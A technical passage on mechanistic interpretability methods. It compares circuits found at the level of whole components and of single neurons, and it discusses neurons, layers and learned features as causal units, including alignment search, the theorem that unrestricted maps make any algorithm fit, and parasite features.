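For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study keeps the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these. The study scores nodes both with EAP-IG, using gradients at five points, and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model and needs only one backward pass. Both methods score all nodes at once, so going from hundreds of components to hundreds of thousands of neurons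 does not require more runs.

Three measures describe the results:

- Reuse is the share of a single-example circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than random nodes of the same number and type, as a fraction of normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other tasks.

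| | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The component-level circuits are similar from one example to the next, but ablating one task's circuit harms the other tasks about as much as its own. The neuron-level circuits are much more specific to a task, but few neurons appear in the circuits for most examples. The pattern is the same when the ablations use mean values instead of zeros.

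The scoring method also has a large effect on which nodes a circuit includes. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits share only 23% of their combined nodes on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share 56%.

Low reuse might mean that neuron scores are noisy, since a single neuron usually has a small effect and small errors can move it above or below the cut-off. It might also mean that the model really uses different neurons on different examples. At least some of the variation seems to be real. In Gemma 2 2B, the study repeated the experiment with features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to re-express an activation vector using a few active units at a time. Ablating the 256 features common to most name-mover examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the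 correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The common features probably represented the prompt template, while the features that selected the name differed between examples.

High reuse at the component level can hide variation at the neuron level. An MLP layer counts as reused whenever it appears in two circuits, even if each circuit uses different neurons within it.

### What ten per cent contains

The comparison keeps 10% of the nodes at both levels, but this does not keep equal amounts of the network. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers. EAP-IG gives the MLP layers such high scores that nearly all of them are among the top 10% of components, and each MLP layer brings all of its neurons with it:

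| Share of components kept | MLP layers among them, by task | Share of all MLP neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.0 | 12% |
| 10% | 20.0–23.7 | 77–91% |
| 20% | 22.8–25.8 | 88–99% |
| 30% | 23.8–25.9 | 92–99.6% |

Keeping 10% of the neurons is therefore closer to keeping 1% of the components than to keeping 10% of them. Llama-3.2-3B is similar to Gemma in that its top 10% of components for addition includes all 28 MLP layers.

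The gap widens when the study combines single-example circuits into task circuits. For Gemma 2 2B, a neuron-level task circuit has 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1% of the model's MLP neurons. The component-level circuit for addition contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Setting that many layers to zero would damage performance on almost any task, so the component-level circuits' lack of specificity is unsurprising. The size of the addition circuit also undermines its random control, because a control of the same type would need 24 MLP layers from outside the circuit and only two remain.

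Circuit size explains only part of the result. In the Gemma models, RelP selects fewer MLP layers, and its component-level circuits have specificity gaps of 13 to 14 points, but in the two Llama models and Qwen3 the RelP gaps are still close to zero. The specificity of neuron-level circuits is measured by comparing them with one another, so it does not depend on the comparison with components.

CircuitKIT has the same difficulty. All 16 MLP layers of Llama-3.2-1B make up 3% of its components, while their neurons make up 11% of the finer nodes. Circuits that keep the same percentage of nodes at each level could therefore score differently because they keep different parts of the model. Seth and colleagues found that circuits of whole components scored above zero in isolation in all six models they compared. Some scores in their neuron-level experiment were below zero, meaning the isolated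 circuit did worse than the full model does on corrupted prompts. Either noisy neuron scores or the mismatch in what the circuits keep could cause this.

A fairer comparison would fix the level of performance and count the neurons or weights each circuit needs to reach it. Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar when they compared two search methods, ACDC and EAP-IG. In Pythia-1.4B, the ACDC circuits had an accuracy of 0.88, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges had an accuracy of 0.02. With five times as many edges, the EAP-IG circuits reached 0.60. On its own, the equal-size comparison would suggest that EAP-IG had found almost nothing relevant.

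### Pruning layers, heads and neurons together

A search does not have to use only one size of node. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give every attention layer, MLP layer, head and neuron its own mask $m$ between 0 and 1. The mask mixes the node's clean and corrupted activations:

$$h = m\,h^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m)\,h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

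Training adjusts all the masks together, rewarding masks that preserve the model's output distribution and its preference for the correct answer, and penalising every mask that stays open. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1. Closing a layer also closes all the neurons inside it.

Haider and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with three tasks: the name-mover task, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing a year so that a war ends after it began. The table compares their circuits with those from Edge Pruning, an earlier method that learns masks for the edges between components. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the full model's, so lower is better.

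| Task and method | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | MLP neurons removed | Accuracy | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 0.169 |
| Names, multi-granular | 76% | 50% | 74% | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Pronouns, Edge Pruning | 72% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.070 |
| Pronouns, multi-granular | 78% | 75% | 91% | 98.4% | 0.337 |
| Years, Edge Pruning | 75% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.044 |
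| Years, multi-granular | 94% | 50% | 91% | 99.2% | 0.048 |

We can use these figures to estimate what share of the neurons in a circuit made of whole layers would be unnecessary. On the years task, the method removed 90.9% of the MLP neurons. Removing half of the MLP layers accounts for 50 of those percentage points, so the other 40.9 points came from layers that stayed in the circuit, or about 82% of the neurons in those layers. The same calculation gives about 47% for the names task and 64% for pronouns.

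This is good evidence that component-level circuits can include many neurons that a task does not need. The comparison with Edge Pruning is weaker evidence about granularity, because the two methods also differ in what they remove and how they train the masks. On the names and pronouns tasks, the smaller circuits match the full model's output distribution much less closely, although their accuracy is about the same. Accuracy only measures whether the correct answer scores higher than one alternative, so a circuit can lose much of the model's other behaviour without becoming less accurate.

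Training the masks may also produce a new way of solving the task instead of revealing the one the model uses. Haider and colleagues raise this concern about zero and mean ablation, and use corrupted activations partly to avoid it. Corrupted activations push the model towards a wrong answer, so the circuit must include components that distinguish the two prompts. This makes a new solution less likely but does not rule it out, because training still selects whichever combination of nodes performs best.

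The method needs less memory than the edge-based alternatives, even though it uses finer nodes. Edge Pruning has to store each component's contribution to the residual stream separately, which node masks don't require. Haider and colleagues report using 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than earlier methods, and they could run the search on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

Another way to save effort would be to search whole components first, then examine neurons only in the components that remain. But if a layer's neurons have large opposite effects, as in the two-path network on the input $(3, 3)$, the search would drop the layer before testing its neurons. Training the masks together may reduce this problem, because the neuron masks can change while the layer is still in the circuit.

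## Whether neurons, layers or features are the right units

A circuit search can only select from units that a researcher defines beforehand, even if it prunes layers, heads and neurons together. Layers, heads and neurons come from the network's architecture. Many researchers instead use features, which they find by training. A feature is usually a direction in a layer's activation space, so its value is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, but it can also be a subspace spanned by several directions. Researchers disagree about which of these units belong in a causal explanation.

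### Neurons as the finest variables

The argument for using neurons as the variables is that a causal model should not lose information. The neuron-level model contains every activation and connection, so anyone who has it can work out the layer-level model or the value of any feature. Coarser models omit connections, rule out interventions or discard values.

The neuron-level model does contain everything, but its variables may not match what the network keeps track of. A concept can involve many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other concepts. A small network that computes AND shows what this does to the causal graph. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it has two hidden neurons without a ReLU:

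$$n_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2, \qquad n_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2$$

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output $y$ is 1 if $0.598\,n_1 + 1.282\,n_2$ is greater than 1.5, and 0 otherwise. Apart from rounding, that weighted sum equals $x_1 + x_2$, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Rotating the hidden layer back gives two features:

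$$f_1 = 0.940\,n_1 + 0.342\,n_2 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = -0.342\,n_1 + 0.940\,n_2 = x_2$$

We can now draw three graphs of the same network:

```
neurons:    x1 → n1, n2      x2 → n1, n2      n1, n2 → y
features:   x1 → f1 → y      x2 → f2 → y
layer:      x1, x2 → H → y
```

In the neuron graph, each input feeds both hidden variables, but in the feature graph, each input feeds only its own feature. The layer-level graph is the same whether we describe the hidden layer by its neurons or by its features.

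Suppose we take $n_1$ to represent $x_1$ and test this by activation patching. On the input $(1, 1)$ the neurons have activations 0.598 and 1.282, and on $(0, 0)$ both are 0. Copying $n_1$ from the run on $(0, 0)$ into the run on $(1, 1)$ should act like changing $x_1$ to 0, which would make the output 0. But the weighted sum falls only from 2 to 1.64, so the output stays at 1. The test succeeds on the other 15 of the 16 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher who tried only a few pairs could easily miss the problem.

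Copying $f_1$ works on all 16. In the same example, we rotate both hidden vectors, copy $f_1$ and rotate the result back. Changing this one concept requires changing both neurons, which become $-0.342$ and $0.940$. The weighted sum is then 1 and the output is 0.

The neuron-level model can represent this experiment, but not as a hard intervention, because a hard intervention holds neurons constant and both neurons still depend on $x_2$ when $f_1$ is fixed at 0. A soft intervention can represent it by giving both neurons new functions that depend only on $x_2$. But if we then fix $f_2$ with a second soft intervention, its functions replace those of the first, and $f_1$ is no longer fixed.

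Geiger and colleagues extend the theory of causal abstraction to such cases by defining a more general operation, an interventional, which computes a variable's new function from its old one. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a whole number and lets the other digits vary. Interventionals can be hard to work with, so Geiger and colleagues pick out classes that share two properties with hard interventions. Changes to different variables give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable replaces the first. Fixing $f_1$ and $f_2$ has both properties, so we can treat the features as variables.

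Trained networks can also need this kind of translation. In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody could find these intermediate results in groups of neurons in a trained network, but that rotating a hidden layer revealed them.

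### Descriptions that are neither finer nor coarser

In the AND network, we can calculate the features from the neurons and the neurons from the features. The two descriptions have the same number of variables and contain the same information, and neither groups the variables of the other. So the fact that features are calculated from neurons doesn't make neurons the finest variables.

The difference between two such descriptions can be larger than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues compare two logic circuits for the hierarchical equality task. Both have inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$ and an output $C$, with two variables in between:

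| | First middle variable | Second middle variable | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit 1 | $B_1$: is $A_1 = A_2$? | $B_2$: is $A_3 = A_4$? | is $B_1 = B_2$? |
| Circuit 2 | $D_1$: is $A_1 = A_2$? | $D_2$: the final answer, from all four inputs | copy of $D_2$ |

We can translate either circuit into the other without losing anything, because $B_1$ is $D_1$ and $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1 = D_2$. But the circuits look like different algorithms, since only circuit 1 compares the second pair as a separate step. Interventions are also harder to translate, because setting $B_1$ to 1 in circuit 1 corresponds to both fixing $D_1$ at 1 in circuit 2 and giving $D_2$ a new function that only checks whether $A_3 = A_4$.

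Constructive abstraction, which builds coarse variables by grouping fine ones, cannot rank these circuits, because changing one into the other doesn't regroup any variables. The argument for neurons is therefore a good reason not to discard information, but it doesn't favor neurons over the many other descriptions that are equally complete. Neurons are clearly the right units for some questions, such as which neurons we can delete to make a network smaller.

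### Layers do not depend on coordinates

If several descriptions of a layer are equally complete, we might want causal claims that hold in all of them. Claims about the whole layer have this advantage over claims about single neurons or features, which depend on the coordinates we choose inside the layer. For example, if we copy the entire hidden vector of the AND network from the run on $(0, 0)$ into the run on $(1, 1)$, the output is 0 whichever coordinates we use. This holds even if the change of coordinates is not linear, as long as we can reverse it.

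Resampling ablation gives the same result in any coordinates, because it replaces the layer's state with its state on another input. Mean ablation gives the same result only if the change of coordinates is linear plus a constant shift. Otherwise, averaging and then converting gives a different vector from converting and then averaging.

In an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of coordinates is not arbitrary, contrary to the argument's assumption. If the hidden neurons of the AND network had a ReLU, then on the input $(0, 1)$ the ReLU would receive $-0.342$ and $0.940$ and return $0$ and $0.940$. In feature coordinates, the vector it receives is $(0, 1)$, which a ReLU applied in those coordinates would leave unchanged. The vector it actually returns is $(0.321, 0.883)$ in feature coordinates. The computation therefore treats the neurons differently from other directions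 in the layer, and a description that ignores this omits part of how the layer works.

This doesn't apply to every number that people call a neuron. The components of a transformer read the residual stream through weight matrices. If we first absorb the normalisation's learned scales into these matrices, we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's outputs. Models that also subtract the mean need one further adjustment. The "neurons" that the CircuitKIT library scores by default are coordinates of the residual stream, so they are arbitrary in this sense. Training may still favour some of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this the privileged bases hypothesis in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, and note that most of the evidence for it is indirect, such as unusually large activations in single coordinates.

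The other problem with layers is that a single layer can serve unrelated functions. In the circuit experiments, removing the whole components selected for one task often harmed other tasks as much as the selected one. A layer-level claim treats everything inside the layer as one variable, so it doesn't depend on coordinates, but it also can't separate these functions. Lowering the threshold of the AND network from 1.5 to 0.5 makes it compute OR, yet the layer-level graph stays the same.

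Layers are suitable units for asking which layers' outputs a prediction depends on. To learn how a layer contributes to the prediction, we have to look inside it, which requires choosing coordinates.

### Features that match concepts

The argument for features is that explanations should use variables that correspond to concepts and control what the network does. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a layer represents many concepts at once. Features are more flexible because a researcher can search all the directions in a layer for one that matches a concept such as grammatical number.

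Philosophers have a related argument for coarse causes, based on a requirement they call proportionality. Yablo illustrates it with a bird that pecks at anything red. In James Woodward's version, which is about interventions, a description of the cause should include the differences that would change the effect and leave out those that would not.

A feature is often a more proportional cause than the neurons that make it up. In the two-path network, for example, the proportional cause of the output is the difference $h_1 - h_2$, and the exact value of each neuron is irrelevant.

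But what counts as proportional depends on the effect, and the difference between the two neurons is no longer enough if the network has a second output that adds them. A proportional feature also need not reveal steps in the computation. In the AND network, the coarsest summary of the hidden layer that still determines the output is whether $f_1 + f_2$ is greater than 1.5. This is equivalent to the output, and it hides that the layer stores the two inputs separately. Proportionality can therefore help us decide how much detail to keep, but only once we have chosen an effect and a place in the network by other means.

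To find features, many researchers use distributed alignment search. They first propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "is the first pair equal?", and then look for that variable in a layer. The search needs an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and convert both hidden vectors with $\phi$.
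2. Copy the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable from the source vector into the base vector.
3. Convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and finish the run on the base input.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same change to its variable, and adjust $\phi$ to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed, and training changes only $\phi$. The score is interchange intervention accuracy on cases that the training did not use.

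The original method only allows $\phi$ to be a rotation or a similar linear map. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts in linear subspaces. But causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against assuming it everywhere, such as the finding that language models place the days of the week on a circle.

### When any algorithm fits

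Sutter and colleagues prove that the test becomes empty if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Given a network and an algorithm for the same task, some map always makes the two agree under every patch built from values that actual inputs produce, including patches that use the results of earlier patches. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
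- Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer makes the network produce that output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The AND network shows the idea behind the proof. An algorithm can compute AND by first checking whether the two inputs are equal, storing the answer as $v$, and outputting 1 if $v$ is true and $x_1$ is 1. The network instead adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

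The hidden layer takes only four states, one for each input. We can choose a map that gives each state its own value on both new coordinates, so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. Copying one coordinate between runs can produce 16 combinations, only 4 of which occur without a patch. We can choose the map so that it sends the other 12 back to any unused hidden states. Let the first coordinate stand for $v$. Copying it from the run on $(0, 0)$ into the run on $(1, 0)$ makes $v$ true, so the algorithm outputs 1. We therefore send this combination to a hidden state for which the network also outputs 1. If we do this for all 12, the network passes every test, because the map contains the algorithm's answers.

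The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with linear maps and with groups of single neurons. The first network they analysed had three layers and solved the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate answers are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

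They also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name-mover task. The proposed algorithm checks whether the sentence has the form "A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to", then chooses the name that was not repeated. Before any training, non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size at near-perfect accuracy. After training, only the two larger models could do the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned less accurately with the two smaller ones. Models that cannot do the task violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not predict these results. A successful alignment is therefore not evidence that a model runs the algorithm, unless we also restrict the map.

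Two other results show that the problem has limits in practice. For a different algorithm, which stores the first object in the hierarchical equality task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the layers contain the information but that the non-linear maps were too small to use it. In the name-mover task, maps also failed when the names differed between training and testing. A map that works like a lookup table would fail in this way, so testing on new names helps guard against such maps.

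Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps seems to help. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear hypothesis attractive, but that they cannot formally justify preferring it. The maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

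The theorem does not undermine layer-level claims, because its maps change the coordinates inside each layer, and whole-layer interventions have the same effects in any coordinates. For the same reason, we cannot use whole-layer interventions to determine which of two algorithms a layer implements.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also find misleading features. They begin with a thought experiment about English grammar. Suppose we add a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male ($-1$) or female ($+1$), but it has no outgoing connections, so it has no effect on the rest of the model. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

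Take the direction halfway between the gender and number directions as a feature. Suppose the verb is plural when the number coordinate is above 0, and that this coordinate is $-0.5$ for both "the man" and "the woman". Written as (gender, number), the states are $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. Copying the halfway feature from the "woman" run into the "man" run adds 1 to both coordinates and gives $(0, 0.5)$, so the verb becomes plural. The patch makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

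Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and sufficiently compact. The map has to stretch the difference between the groups until it pushes the output across the threshold. The same stretching enlarges differences within each group, and these must stay small enough that patching between two members of one group leaves the output alone. In symbols, if $s$ is the spread within a group, $d$ is the smallest difference between the groups, $D$ is the longest distance a patch may have to cover and $g$ is the shortest distance from any state to the edge of its output region, the condition is

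$$s \cdot \frac{D}{d} < g$$

A similar theorem holds for rotations, with stricter conditions.

Their experiments used maps that rotate a layer and then apply any invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they looked for the absurd rule that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. Patching the feature they found strongly affected the verb's number. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

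The other experiment tested for the carry in two-digit addition, which a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed as a plausible variable. Llama-3.1-8B has to carry a 1 into the tens column when it adds 27 and 64, but not when it adds 18 and 11. Patching the carry value from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible maps found it.

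To check whether this feature was parasitic, the researchers moved hidden states to points throughout the two-dimensional space found with the map and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving hidden states along it didn't change the answer, while moving them along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. The feature for the absurd grammar rule looked much the same. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, as we would expect if the model uses the feature.

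They also deleted the two-dimensional space from the layer. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted random spaces of the same size. The space is therefore almost unnecessary for addition, although they acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden part of the damage. In another experiment, they used the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10. A real carry would not be expected to do this, which makes it more likely that the map created the link.

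The definition is the weakest part of the argument. A feature is parasitic only if its two directions operate independently in the model, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer no complete test of that independence. They expect it to be sufficient, in general, that the directions concern unrelated things in the training data, such as gender and verb number, or that moving along one doesn't affect how the other steers the output. The first condition clearly applies to the absurd grammar rule. The carry experiment relies on the second, so its conclusion is less certain.

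A parasite feature resembles the "interpretability illusion" that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, in which a patch combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect doesn't by itself make a feature unfaithful. The steering direction in a parasite feature can be one that the model normally uses, so checking for inactive directions would not always expose the feature.

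### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if an alignment isn't parasitic, it may not be the only one. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. Similarly, circuits with different edges were largely interchangeable in the word-frequency experiments. Having multiple alignments is a separate problem from parasite features, because a network's only passing alignment could still be parasitic.

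Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem about unrestricted maps to an argument in philosophy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to program states, far too many physical systems run far too many programs. Many philosophers thought that also requiring the right causal relations would solve this problem. The theorem shows that this isn't enough, because the alignments it guarantees have those causal relations too.

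They accept the result. On their account, a network implements every algorithm that fits under a permitted class of maps, and if all maps are permitted, it implements a great many. Each of these algorithms gives researchers real control over the network, because they know which internal change produces which output. But an algorithm can be implemented in this sense without being a good explanation.

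Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation must also predict what happens in new situations. They imagine a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child checks whether the two items in each pair are equal and then compares the two answers, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, a feature that stands for "these two are equal" should take the right value for objects that were not used to find it. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether language models would answer new versions of a question correctly. This is stronger evidence for features than accuracy on the original task, because a lookup table would not help with new versions.

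Whether a feature is good enough depends on what we want to do with it. We can use the carry feature in Llama to change the model's answers on a known set of sums, even if the feature is parasitic. But to predict where the model will make mistakes in sums it hasn't seen, we need a feature that the model itself uses when it adds.
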